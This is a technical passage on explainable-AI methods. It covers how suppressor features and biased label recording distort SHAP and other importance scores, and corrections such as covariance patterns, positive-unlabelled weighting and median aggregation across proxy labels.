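Let the outcome $z$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $\eta$ be normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 4. The features are

$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta.$$

A model that uses only $x_2$ can do no better than chance, and one that uses only $x_1$ is correct at most 69% of the time. The model $f=x_1-x_2$ removes the noise and is always correct.

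Both features average 0, so their marginal SHAP values in this model are simply $x_1$ and $-x_2$. The average absolute values are 1.79 and 1.60, which gives $x_2$ 47% of the total. The other common scores credit it too:

| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP, average absolute value | 1.79 | 1.60 |
| Conditional SHAP, average absolute value | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 10 | 8 |
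| Refit importance, squared error | 1 | 0.80 |

Without $x_2$, the squared error of the best model rises from 0 to 0.80, so anyone who wants accurate predictions should keep measuring it.

### How one feature links another to the outcome

The outcome and the noise both affect $x_1$, which makes it a collider, like the arrest records in the earlier simulation:

$$z\;\longrightarrow\;x_1\;\longleftarrow\;x_2$$

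The outcome and $x_2$ are therefore related among cases with the same $x_1$. For example, if $x_1=1$, then either $z=1$ and the noise is 0, or $z=-1$ and the noise is 2, and we can tell which from $x_2$.

This is why conditional SHAP credits $x_2$ even though it accounts for the correlation. Learning $x_2$ first doesn't change the expected prediction, but learning it after $x_1$ does. For a case with $x_1=4$ and $x_2=3$, the expected prediction is 0.76 given $x_1$ alone and 1 given both. The score of $x_2$ is therefore $\tfrac12(1-0.76)=0.12$, and $x_1$ gets the other 0.88.

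*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) uses a simulated blood test to show how easily people could misread such a score. The simulated patients had eaten breakfast against their doctor's orders. Diabetes adds 40 to the glucose reading, and each unit of carbohydrate at breakfast adds 0.4. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes. But by the paper's formula, a patient with a reading of 140 has a 93% chance of diabetes after eating 60 units of carbohydrate and only a 2% chance after eating 100, because the bigger breakfast accounts for the high reading. High carbohydrate intake therefore gets negative Shapley values, as if a large breakfast protected people from diabetes.

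### The covariance correction

The weights of the model $x_1-x_2$ are 1 and −1. Multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the features gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Stefan Haufe and others proposed this correction in 2014 for models of brain-imaging data. A weight measures how the model's output changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same. The corrected value is the covariance between the feature and the output, $\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,f)$, which shows whether the two rise and fall together. Here $x_2$ gets 0 because the model's output contains none of the noise.

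The correction works only for linear models, because it multiplies the model's weights and a nonlinear model has no single weight for each feature. One can still compute the covariance between a feature and any model's output, but covariance measures only linear trends. If a model predicts $x^2$ and $x$ is symmetric around zero, the covariance is 0 even though $x$ completely determines the prediction.

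### Which methods credit compensating features

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a more general version of the example, in which the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. They found that $x_2$ gets a non-zero score from marginal and conditional SHAP, permutation importance, LIME, gradients, integrated gradients and partial dependence plots. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to a case that would alter the model's decision, also change $x_2$.

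The covariance correction and FIRM both give $x_2$ a score of zero. FIRM averages the predictions among cases with the same value of a feature and measures how much this average varies across the feature's values. Both methods relate each feature to the predictions without holding any other feature fixed.

Shapley values depend on which quantity is divided among the features. One version divides $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues show that $x_2$ gets zero if all the shares are computed from the full model's weights, but not if a new model is fitted for every set of features. In the example with variance 4, linear models explain 20% of the variance with $x_1$ alone, none with $x_2$ alone and all of it with both, so refitting gives $x_2$ a share of 0.4.

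Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested the methods on simulated images of 8 × 8 pixels. A signal that depended on the image's class appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distracting pattern unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. A classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distracting pattern from the upper left. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They used AUC to measure how well each method's scores separated the pixels that contained signal from the rest.

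At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. The covariance correction, FIRM and two neural-network versions of the correction came close to an AUC of 1, while SHAP did moderately well. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, not much better than chance. Permutation importance scored the upper right corner, which contained no signal, higher than the lower left corner, which contained only signal.

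The benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it is related to the class, and the covariance correction measures nearly the same thing. But the classifiers did use the upper right corner, so these results don't show that the low-scoring methods describe the classifiers badly.

### Extensions to nonlinear models

Recent work has adapted the correction to other models. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend it to generalised additive models, which fit a separate curve $f_j$ to each feature and add up the results. Many analysts consider these models easy to interpret because they can plot every curve, but the curve of a compensating feature isn't flat. Their method, PatternGAM, replaces the feature in the covariance with its curve:

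$$a_j=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(f_j(x_j),\,g(\hat y)\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(g(\hat y)\bigr)},$$

where $g(\hat y)$ is the sum of the curves, for instance the predicted log-odds. In slides on the same work, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe a model of patient deaths trained on hospital records. One feature in it was uninformative about mortality on its own. Another was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction. Reading the second feature's curve as its relationship to mortality would get the sign wrong.

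*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method for correcting explanations of single predictions. Like LIME, PatternLocal first fits a linear model that approximates the original model near the case being explained. It then computes the covariance between each feature and the linear model's output over the training data, giving more weight to cases near the one being explained.

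In one test example, the label depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Two features each contain one of the signals with shared noise added or subtracted, and a third feature contains only that noise. LIME, SHAP and gradients gave the third feature substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

Gjølbye and colleagues use the covariances of the whole dataset to derive a score of exactly zero for that feature. If the weights instead follow a normal curve around the case, the score is zero only when the neighbourhood is very wide. In a very small neighbourhood, the features vary almost independently, so the corrected scores become proportional to the uncorrected ones. An analyst therefore has to choose between a close approximation of the model and an effective correction.

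PatternLocal generally outperformed the other methods on artificial images of shapes in noise. In one setting, with moving and rotating shapes and spatially smooth noise, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better, although they ignore the model. Smooth noise creates compensating pixels because it makes pixels outside a shape correlate with pixels inside it, as *EXACT* (2024) explains.

Martin and Haufe change the Shapley value itself. When they add a feature to a set $S$ of known features, they treat the features in $S$ as if someone had set their values instead of observing them:

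$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,\mathrm{do}(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(S)].$$

Setting $x_1$ to 1 gives no information about the noise or the outcome, so $x_2$ remains uninformative and scores 0. Knowing $x_2$ still raises the score of $x_1$. In the diabetes example, breakfast scores 0 and the more precise diagnosis raises the score of glucose instead.

In a second simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values gave it a negative score. The other features were two blood-sugar measurements, which both diabetes and body mass index affected. The new method gave high body mass index a positive score.

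The method requires a causal graph and trains new models for every set of features, so it describes the data more than any particular model. Its scores also need not add up to the prediction minus the average. For the case with $x_1=4$ and $x_2=3$, they add up to 0.88 instead of 1.

### Must an important feature be related to the outcome?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a method should call a feature important only if the feature is statistically related to the outcome:

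$$\text{feature } j \text{ is important}\;\Rightarrow\;X_j\not\perp Y.$$

They base their argument on how people use the scores. A scientist looking for new disease markers would waste time on $x_2$, and a doctor who tried to treat patients by changing it would achieve nothing. A radiologist who saw a high score for a feature known to be unrelated to cancer might reject a model that works well.

Chen and colleagues' argument for marginal SHAP, that scores should be faithful to the model, leads to the opposite conclusion, because the model $x_1-x_2$ does use $x_2$. If someone enters a value of $x_2$ that is off by 1, the prediction is also off by 1, and a score of 0 for $x_2$ would hide this from anyone checking how the model responds to bad data. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know which features a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones, but they object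 to using that list to answer other questions.

What "using" a feature means is also open to question. Changing the entry for $x_2$ alone changes the model's prediction. But if the noise that $x_2$ measures rises by 1, both features rise by 1 and the prediction stays the same.

The difference matters for fairness. Suppose $x_2$ is a protected attribute such as age, and $x_1$ is a test score that age affects for reasons unrelated to ability. Demographic parity, a common fairness standard, requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute. Raskutti and colleagues include this independence among their definitions of irrelevance. The model $x_1-x_2$ meets the standard because it uses age to remove age's effect on the test score. A model that uses only $x_1$ does not meet it, even though age would have no importance score. An auditor who sees a high importance score for a protected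 attribute therefore needs to check whether the model exploits the attribute or corrects for it.

Requiring each feature to be related to the outcome on its own excludes features that matter only in combination. In the earlier example, neither coin alone is related to whether the two differ, so neither could count as important. Martin and Haufe acknowledge this problem and illustrate it with the product of two features. Their example would work if the features were 1 or −1, but they use 0 and 1, and each feature then predicts the product on its own.

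The requirement also does not protect against bad labels. On the landslide map, the road is strongly related to the recorded landslides, so it would pass any test that uses the records.

It isn't clear that scores reliably show what image models have learned either. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a set of photographs. In the first, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark added, so it helped to identify dogs. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The networks trained on the first version had learned to rely on the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it was equally common for both animals.

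Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three versions, including for networks trained on images without it. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the scores for that area, but whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Giving the watermark some importance is reasonable even for the networks trained without it, because adding watermarks to half the test images lowered their AUC from 0.90 to 0.87. But a developer could not have used these scores to find the networks that had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut.

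### Compensating for uneven records

A feature can also compensate for the way people recorded another feature. Suppose that past arrests are the sum of a person's behaviour $B$ and the level of policing $P$ in the neighbourhood, which are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. Let $r$ be the share of the difference in behaviour that persists into the future. The best prediction of future offending is then

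$$r\,(\text{past arrests}-P).$$

As in the earlier simulation by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, policing is unrelated to offending but has a negative weight because subtracting it corrects the arrest record.

If the label is future arrests, policing also adds to the label, and the best prediction becomes

$$r\times\text{past arrests}+(1-r)\,P.$$

With $r=0.5$, policing has a weight of −0.5 in the offending model and +0.5 in the arrest model. In both models, the average absolute SHAP values are 0.56 for past arrests and 0.40 for policing, so their bar charts are identical, even though the offending model removes the effect of policing and the arrest model increases it. For someone with average behaviour in a neighbourhood where policing is two standard deviations above average, the offending model predicts average offending, while the arrest model predicts arrests 2 units above average.

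If behaviour persists completely, so that $r=1$, the arrest model gives policing a weight of 0, and policing gets a score of 0. The model's predictions still contain the full effect of policing, because past arrests do. The offending model gives policing a weight of −1, which cancels this effect, so its predictions don't depend on policing.

The covariance correction is useful here because it gives policing 0 in the offending model and 1 in the arrest model for any value of $r$. It does so because it measures whether predictions rise with policing. It doesn't show whether predictions should rise, since an accurate model of offending would also have a positive value if people in heavily policed neighbourhoods really did offend more.

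### Large scores that nearly cancel

Compensation often produces large scores with opposite signs. In the case with $x_1=4$ and $x_2=3$, the marginal SHAP values are +4 and −3, but the prediction is only 1 above average. The scores grow with the noise. If the noise had a variance of 100 instead of 4, the average absolute SHAP values would be 8.02 and 7.98, although the model would still predict only 1 or −1. A SHAP score for the two features as a group would be 1 or −1 regardless of the noise.

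The same pattern can arise by chance when two features are near-duplicates. Suppose two thermometers have a correlation of 0.99 and variance 1, and the label is the average of their readings plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. In a linear regression on 50 cases, each weight has a standard error of about 2, so weights of 3 and −2 would not be unusual, although both true weights are 0.5. With those weights, the average absolute SHAP values would be 2.39 and 1.60, but only 0.84 for the pair as a group. The second thermometer would seem to lower the prediction strongly, even though higher readings go with higher labels.

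Retraining on new data helps to distinguish the two situations. The weight of $x_2$ would be −1 every time, while the thermometers' weights would change and often swap signs. Refit importance also helps, because removing $x_2$ raises the squared error from 0 to 0.80, while removing one thermometer, with enough training data, raises it only from 4 to 4.005.

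## Estimating how the labels were recorded and correcting for it

Correcting importance scores for missing positives requires separating the true probability of the outcome, $q(x)$, from the probability that a positive is recorded, $e(x)$. The records determine only the product of the two, $m(x)=e(x)\,q(x)$, as in the landslide map example.

Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, describe two ways to change the factors without changing their product. The first is to halve $e$ and double $q$, as long as no probability exceeds 1. This multiplies every SHAP score for the probability $q$ by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. The second is to exchange the two functions, which is much worse because the scores then rank features by how well they predict where people report landslides instead of how well they predict landslides.

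### What can separate the two factors

Sometimes the recording probabilities are known, for example when a tax office audits a fixed share of the returns from each industry. Otherwise, researchers can estimate them by surveying part of the study area completely. If geologists search some steep places away from roads and find 100 landslides, 25 of which are already in the records, the estimated recording probability for such places is 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.34.

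Two lists of the same events can replace the survey if they miss events independently. If one list has 125 landslides, the other has 200, and 50 are on both, the second list contains 40% of the landslides on the first. It probably also contains about 40% of all landslides, so the total is about 500. If dense forest keeps the same landslides off both lists, the lists overlap more than independent ones would, and this estimate is too low.

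Knowing which features affect recording also helps, but it may not separate a feature's effect on recording from its effect on the outcome. On the landslide map, records are four times as common near roads as elsewhere. Even if a geologist knows that only roads could affect recording, the same map would result if every landslide were recorded and landslides were four times as common near roads.

The geologist also needs to know that roads don't affect landslides. Then the fourfold difference must come from recording, and the fivefold difference between steep and flat places must come from the landslides themselves. Only the overall level of $q$ remains unknown, and it doesn't affect the ranking.

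### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

Positive-unlabelled learning treats a missing label as unknown instead of negative. It suits data such as reports of drug side effects, where a report is good evidence of a side effect but the lack of a report isn't good evidence that there was none.

The simplest methods assume that every true positive has the same probability $c$ of being recorded, an assumption called "selected completely at random". The true probability is then $m(x)/c$, so only $c$ needs to be estimated. A common method estimates $c$ by averaging the model's predictions $m(x)$ over the recorded positives. This works only if the features separate positives from negatives perfectly, which is the strongest of several assumptions that Bekker and colleagues list.

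The method fails badly on the landslide map. If people record 62.5% of landslides everywhere, $m$ is 0.3125 at steep places and 0.0625 at flat ones, and five sixths of the records come from steep places. The average of $m$ over the records is then 0.27, less than half the true recording rate of 0.625. Dividing by it would give steep places a landslide probability of 1.15. The weaker assumption that the outcome is certain for at least some kinds of case is also false here.

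A constant $c$ doesn't change the order of SHAP scores for probabilities, so the correction matters only for the size of those scores and for scores on the log-odds scale.

*Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) assumes that diagnosis is random within each group but allows its rate to differ between groups. This assumption is weaker than fully random recording but stronger than letting recording depend on any feature. The method estimates the ratio of two groups' prevalences without estimating either prevalence, so it needs the probability of the condition given the symptoms only up to a constant factor.

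*Estimating Mutual Information in Under-Reported Variables* (Sechidis, Sperrin and colleagues, 2016) uses prior knowledge of misreporting to correct estimates of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. It deals with survey answers that people tend to falsify, such as whether the mother of an underweight baby smoked. Mutual information is closer to an importance score than predictive accuracy is, but it describes associations in the data, not a fitted model.

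### Weighting each record by 1/e(x)

If the recording probabilities vary but are known, one can correct the training data. A recorded landslide with a recording probability $e$ of 0.25 stands for four landslides, of which three are probably missing from the records. Bekker and colleagues therefore give each recorded positive a weight of $1/e$, here 4, and add a copy labelled negative with a weight of $1-1/e$, here −3. The negative weight offsets the three missing landslides, which the data wrongly count as negatives.

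The table applies this to 1,000 places of each kind.

| Kind of place | Recorded landslides | Places without a record | $e$ | Weighted positives | Weighted negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep, near a road | 500 | 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Steep, no road | 125 | 875 | 0.25 | 125 × 4 = 500 | 875 − 125 × 3 = 500 |
| Flat, near a road | 100 | 900 | 1 | 100 | 900 |
| Flat, no road | 25 | 975 | 0.25 | 25 × 4 = 100 | 975 − 25 × 3 = 900 |

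The weighted shares of positives are 50% at steep places and 10% at flat ones, whether or not a road is nearby. A model trained on these weighted counts learns the true probabilities, and its SHAP scores at a steep place near a road are the correct 0.2 for slope and 0 for the road. Bekker and colleagues prove that, with the right $e$, the weighted training loss equals, on average, the loss on the true labels.

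Errors in $e$ go straight into the scores:

| Assumed $e$ away from roads | Slope | Road |
|---|---|---|
| No correction ($e=1$) | 0.1625 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 (correct) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.20 |

An estimate that is double the true value removes only a third of the road's false score. An estimate that is half the true value makes roads seem to prevent landslides and produces a larger error than no correction would. Bekker and colleagues likewise expect underestimates of $e$ to bias a model more than overestimates.

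Weighting also makes the results noisier. With complete records, the number of landslides at 1,000 steep places without a road would have a standard error of 16. If only a quarter of the landslides were recorded and each was counted four times, the standard error would be 42. Weighting can't correct for areas where no landslides are recorded, such as the Molasse zone after the larger deletion, because there are no records to weight.

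In *PUe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to neural networks. They divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, so an error that makes every recording probability too low by the same factor cancels out. Their version still needs the overall share of positives, which they assume is known. Adding it to four existing methods raised accuracy by 0.2 to 7.6 percentage points on handwritten digits, small photographs and brain scans.

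One of their tests used photographs of four kinds of vehicle as the positives. The correction made no real difference when all four were equally common among the labelled images. It raised accuracy from 84.5% to 87.0% when their shares were 72%, 15%, 10% and 3%. The gain was smaller, from 86.7% to 88.2%, when one kind made up 86% and another only 2%. Wang and colleagues explain that with so few labelled images of a kind, the estimated recording probabilities fall close to zero.

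In experiments by Bekker and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, weighting improved predictions, but neither group computed importance scores. Weighting should improve those scores too if $e$ is right, as it does in the landslide example.

### Estimating both factors together

If $e$ is unknown, one can try to learn it and $q$ from the same records. Bekker and colleagues alternate between two steps. The first calculates how likely each unrecorded case is to be positive:

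$$P(\text{positive}\mid\text{no record},x)=\frac{q(x)\,(1-e(x))}{1-q(x)\,e(x)}.$$

For a steep place without a road, this is $0.375/0.875=0.43$, which matches the 375 missing landslides among 875 places in the count table. The second step retrains both models. The model of $q$ treats each such place as 43% positive and 57% negative. The model of $e$ learns which cases have records, weighting each case by its probability of being positive. The two steps repeat until the estimates converge.

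To test this, the researchers added artificial features to eight datasets and made each label's probability of being recorded, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, depend on them. They gave the program the list of these features. The program almost always predicted the true labels better than methods that assume labels are recorded at random, and it estimated the recording probabilities accurately in seven of the eight datasets.

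In a simulation by Weng and Engelhard, the outcome model performed much worse without that information. They simulated 4,000 patients with four features. Two features determined who would develop a condition, and the other two determined how soon doctors would diagnose it. Half the patients developed the condition, but half of these were still undiagnosed at the end of the study. When the recording model could use only the two features that affect diagnosis, the outcome model had an AUC of 0.90, as high as a model trained on the true labels. When both models could use all four features, the AUC averaged 0.57 and varied greatly between runs.

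The two models had often swapped roles. Weng and Engelhard suggest that the recording model learns faster because it trains directly on the recorded labels, so it picks up the pattern the outcome model should have learned. In a version where diagnosis didn't depend on the features, the unrestricted method had an AUC of 0.24, far worse than guessing, while plain logistic regression on the recorded labels had 0.90. An importance chart from such a model would be useless, and a complicated correction can be worse than none.

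Another way to separate the two functions is to assume a shape for each. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, prove that if $e$ and $q$ both follow logistic regressions, their product determines both sets of weights, but not which set belongs to which function. They assign the sets by assuming that the outcome's weights are larger in total. If that assumption is wrong, an analyst will mistake the weights for recording for the weights for the outcome. The proof also requires features that can take any value, so it doesn't apply to a map with only two yes-or-no features.

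Diagnosis dates can help when nobody knows which features affect recording. A mixture cure model estimates both whether a patient will ever have the condition and how long diagnosis takes. In Weng and Engelhard's main simulation, one such model reached an AUC of 0.89 with all four features. But the study must last until new diagnoses have nearly stopped, because otherwise the model can't distinguish patients who haven't been diagnosed yet from healthy ones.

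Other 2026 papers on biased recording also aim at classification. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) uses additional confidence values for the recorded positives, and *A proposal for PU classification under Non-SCAR using clustering and logistic model* (2026) combines clustering with a logistic model. Furmańczyk and colleagues judged their method by its accuracy and the error in its probabilities, and Weng and Engelhard measured how well models rank patients. Better probabilities should lead to better importance scores, but a good AUC gives less assurance because a model can rank patients well while assigning importance wrongly among correlated features.

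### Testing whether recording was random

Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, offer a test that could tell an analyst whether any of this is necessary. If recording is random, the recorded positives should resemble all the positives. Since nobody knows who all the positives are, the test first has to guess:

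1. Train a model on the recorded labels and rank the unlabelled cases by its predictions.
2. Add the highest-ranked cases to the recorded positives until the group is as large as the assumed number of true positives.
3. Measure how much the features of the recorded positives differ from those of the whole group.
4. Label members of the group at random many times (the researchers used 300) and measure the same difference each time.
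5. Reject random recording if fewer than 5% of the random labellings give a difference at least as large as the real one.

The researchers tried four measures of difference and recommend one that adds up, over all features, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It kept false alarms within 5% on all seven real datasets. When recording depended moderately on one feature, the measure detected this in all trials on banknote data but in only 24% of trials on breast tumour data. When recording depended on the same combination of features as the outcome, the measure detected this in just 6% of trials on image segment data, barely above the false alarm rate. This kind of dependence is probably common, since people tend to record the most obvious cases.

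The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the guess in step 2 is right. On the landslide map it would be wrong, because many steep places have no landslide. Suppose people record 62.5% of landslides everywhere, so recording is random. Of the 750 recorded landslides in the 4,000 places, 83% are at steep places. The test adds the 450 places with the highest predictions, all of them steep, which raises the steep share of the combined group to 90%. With this many records, random labelling would almost never produce such a gap, so the test would wrongly reject random recording.

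An analyst who assumes too many positives will also get more false alarms. Even with a perfect guess in step 2, passing the test doesn't rule out recording that depends on something missing from the data. If the landslide data contained slope but not the road, the recorded landslides would have the same mix of steep and flat places as all landslides, because slope and road are independent. Leaving out the road would do little harm here because it would only shrink slope's score.

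### Holding observer effort constant

Ecologists often know what affects recording even if they don't know how strongly. Warton, Renner and Ramp (2013), in *Model-Based Control of Observer Bias for the Analysis of Presence-Only Data*, studied chance sightings of 62 plant species near Sydney, many of which came from places near main roads and towns. They modelled the expected number of sightings per square kilometre as

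$$\log\lambda=\text{environment}(x)+\text{observers}(z),$$

where $x$ contains temperature, rainfall and past fires, and $z$ contains the distances to the nearest main road and urban area. To predict where a species grows, they set both distances to zero everywhere, as if every place were next to a road and a town. Like the mixed-effects models for landslides, this uses the bias-describing features in training but removes their effect from the predictions.

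The two parts must add up without interacting. If they do, the choice of common value doesn't matter on the log scale, and the correction leaves the marginal SHAP values for the environmental features unchanged, so one can ignore the bars for the observer features. On the probability scale, the common value changes the size of the scores. Setting every place on the landslide map to either "near a road" or "no road" gives the road a score of 0, but "near a road" gives slope its correct score of 0.2 at steep places, while "no road" gives it 0.05.

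Systematic surveys of the same region provided a good test, because they also recorded where each species was absent. Warton and colleagues divided the region into squares 32 kilometres wide and tested each model on squares left out of its training data. The correction improved the AUC for 52 of the 62 species, though the average improvement was small.

The researchers also compared it with a popular alternative that uses sightings of other species as the negative cases. If observers favour the same places for every species, the bias cancels out. But this method measures a species' share of all sightings, which depends on the other species. In their example, a plant occurs in 20% of the grid cells in each of two habitats, but the second habitat has twice as many species. The plant's share of sightings falls from 50% to 25%, so a feature that distinguishes the habitats would seem to matter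 even though the plant is equally common in both.

The new correction did better than this alternative for 40 species and worse for 22. But the alternative did much better for four species that the new correction fitted poorly, and the average difference was not statistically significant.

Roads in the region tend to follow ridges and most people live near the coast, so the observer features are correlated with the environment. This makes their effects hard to separate, especially for rare plants with few sightings. As with forests in the mixed-effects models, the correction also removes any real effect that roads have on where a plant grows. Warton and colleagues tested predictions but didn't compare importance scores with known effects.

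Another option is to train only on areas that people have surveyed effectively. On the landslide map, a model trained only on places near roads would predict 0.5 for steep places and 0.1 for flat ones, and slope would get its correct score of 0.2. This doesn't require an estimate of $e$, provided that recording doesn't vary within the surveyed area. But the training data would include no places away from roads, so the model couldn't be used to score the road, and its score for slope would apply elsewhere only if slope has the same effect there.

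### Taking the median over several proxy labels

Zhang and colleagues compare explanations of models trained on several proxy labels for the same outcome, whereas the methods above try to repair one set of labels. Theirs is the only method here whose developers tested importance scores against a known truth. It trains one model per label source and computes marginal SHAP values for each model with the same background data. For each case and feature, it takes the median of the signed scores across models, then averages the absolute values of these medians across cases to get global scores.

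In the simulation, biased label sources lead to nonzero importance scores for $x_3$, which has no effect on the true outcome. For a case with $x_3=0.5$, $x_3$ scores 0 with an unbiased source and 0.09 with a biased one. If two of five sources are biased, the median of the five scores is 0 and the mean is 0.036. If three are biased, the median is 0.09.

The median is guaranteed to equal the true score only if more than half of the sources are clean, meaning that they give the true score for that feature and case. The middle value is then the true score, however wrong the other sources are. The clean sources can differ from one feature to the next, and the sources don't have to be independent.

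Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can do better without further assumptions. If two of four sources give 0 and two give 0.09, the data would look the same whichever value were true. With only two sources, a single biased one causes the same problem.

Sources can agree because they share the same bias. For example, arrests, convictions and police stops might all give a neighbourhood the same high score because all three depend on policing. An analyst therefore needs outside evidence, such as a validation study, that most of the sources are unbiased.

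Sources can also differ in the scale of their scores. If one source records a random 90% of true cases and another a random 30%, the scores from the first are three times as large. Correcting this also requires outside evidence. Without it, the median score still has the right sign, and is zero when it should be, as long as most sources are clean. But it may be the wrong size, and ranking features by it may put them in the wrong order.

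### When to abstain

If the evidence is too weak to support a single number, Zhang and colleagues report a range. The analyst states how many sources might be biased and how far a clean source's score might be from the truth. The range includes every value that is compatible with enough of the sources.

Suppose five sources give a feature scores of 0.05, 0.06, 0.06, −0.20 and 0.30. If at most two sources are biased and the others are within 0.01 of the truth, the true score is between 0.05 and 0.06, and therefore positive. If unbiased sources can be off by up to 0.10, the range is −0.04 to 0.15, and the analyst should not report a sign. If the analyst assumes that at most one source is biased, no value is close enough to four of the five scores under either tolerance, so at least one assumption must be wrong.

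In a test with five sources, two of them biased, the range always contained the true score when the stated assumptions were correct. At one level of tolerance, it showed whether the score was positive or negative for 95% to 97% of the scores for features that truly mattered, and every sign was right. When the researchers assumed only one biased source, the range was always empty. When they halved the tolerance, the range contained the true score in only 12% to 23% of cases, but it often wasn't empty. An empty range is therefore a useful warning that the assumptions are wrong, but wrong assumptions don't always produce one.

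### Results with known and unknown preferences

The main benchmark varied the number of sources, the number of biased ones and the strength of the bias. With two of five sources biased, the false feature's global score was 0.06 times the average score of the two real drivers, compared with the earlier figure of 1.57 times with three biased. In 20 new runs with two biased sources, taking the median gave a ratio of 0.115, and a more elaborate method, which splits the scores into a common pattern and a few large errors, gave 0.142.

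With three unbiased sources, the simple mean had a lower error than the median (0.18 versus 0.21) because it uses all the data more efficiently. With one biased source, the median had the lower error (0.25 versus 0.43).

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on Amazon reviews of CDs and vinyl records, where nobody knows the true preferences. They used 5,000 customers and seven features of each customer's first 12 reviews, such as average rating and level of activity. One proxy label recorded whether the customer's next four reviews included a given genre. The other two came from profiles that the language models Qwen and Llama wrote from the customer's earlier reviews. For comparison, they explained a model that predicted whether the customer would later give an album in that genre at least four stars.

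For all four genres, the median differed from this comparison model in the sign of a score less often than the behaviour label alone did. For rock, the rate fell from 41.5% to 36.1%. But the mean of the three sources did better than the median in seven of eight comparisons. The comparison models were also poor, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.63 and probabilities less accurate than a constant guess, so closer agreement with them is weak evidence that the scores reflect what customers like.

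The two language models also read the same reviews, so they could easily share a bias, and the median cannot correct for bias in two of the three sources. Even assuming that none of the three sources was biased, the range settled the sign of at most 1.4% of scores. For rock, 22 of the 34 settled signs that the researchers could check disagreed with the comparison model. The researchers traced the wide ranges for rock mainly to the Llama labels, and recommend either replacing those labels or finding better outside evidence for their scale.

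## Testing scores on data with a known answer

Nobody knows what the Amazon customers really like, so we can't tell which importance scores for their data are right. Researchers avoid this problem by building a dataset or altering a real one so that they know the answer in advance. They plant a signal such as a watermark, train a model, confirm that the model uses the signal, and then check whether the signal gets a high score. Without the confirmation, a low score could simply mean that the model didn't use the signal.

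### What counts as the correct answer

| Question | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Which features does the model use? | Changing a feature's value and running the model again |
| Which features predict the recorded label? | The rule that produced the labels, including any planted errors |
| Which features are related to the true outcome? | The same rule before the researchers added errors |

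On the landslide map with missing records, the road is a correct answer to the second question but not to the third. Whether it is correct for the first depends on the model.

Each question also needs to be stated more exactly. Suppose rain makes soil wet and only wet soil causes landslides. Rain then affects landslides but adds nothing to a prediction that already uses soil moisture. Raskutti and colleagues give the general form of this example and warn against benchmarking methods together unless they all test for the same kind of irrelevance.

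When features are correlated, testers must also choose how to divide the true importance among them. In a simulation with groups of five correlated features, Caraker and colleagues defined the true importance as equal within each group. They acknowledge that other divisions are valid, because if a model uses only one of two correlated features, that feature should get all the credit.

Some tests compare a trained model's importance scores with the rule that produced the labels. In its simplest benchmark, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates labels from five features, adds 15 features of pure noise and trains a neural network. It then compares the network's attributions with the formula behind the labels, using only the cases the network classifies correctly (about 921 of 1,000). As in Cickovic and Serafino's simulation, a mismatch could reflect what the network learned rather than a flaw in the attributions.

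Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) calculate the correct importance scores from the model itself in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. One of their networks classifies silhouettes of artificial birds, and they define a wing's importance as the drop in the network's output when they erase the wing. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the network has learned to handle such images. The method works even for an inaccurate model, because the correct scores describe what the model does.

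For tabular data, one study lowers one feature by a hundredth of its range and measures the change in output. It reports significant limitations in the nine methods it tested, but such a small step favors methods that measure local slopes. The labels in this test depend on whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. For a case far above the threshold, one small step changes almost nothing, so the test treats the correct importance of every feature as close to zero. SHAP with an all-zero baseline must still divide nearly the whole prediction among the features, so its scores can differ from the test's answer without being wrong.

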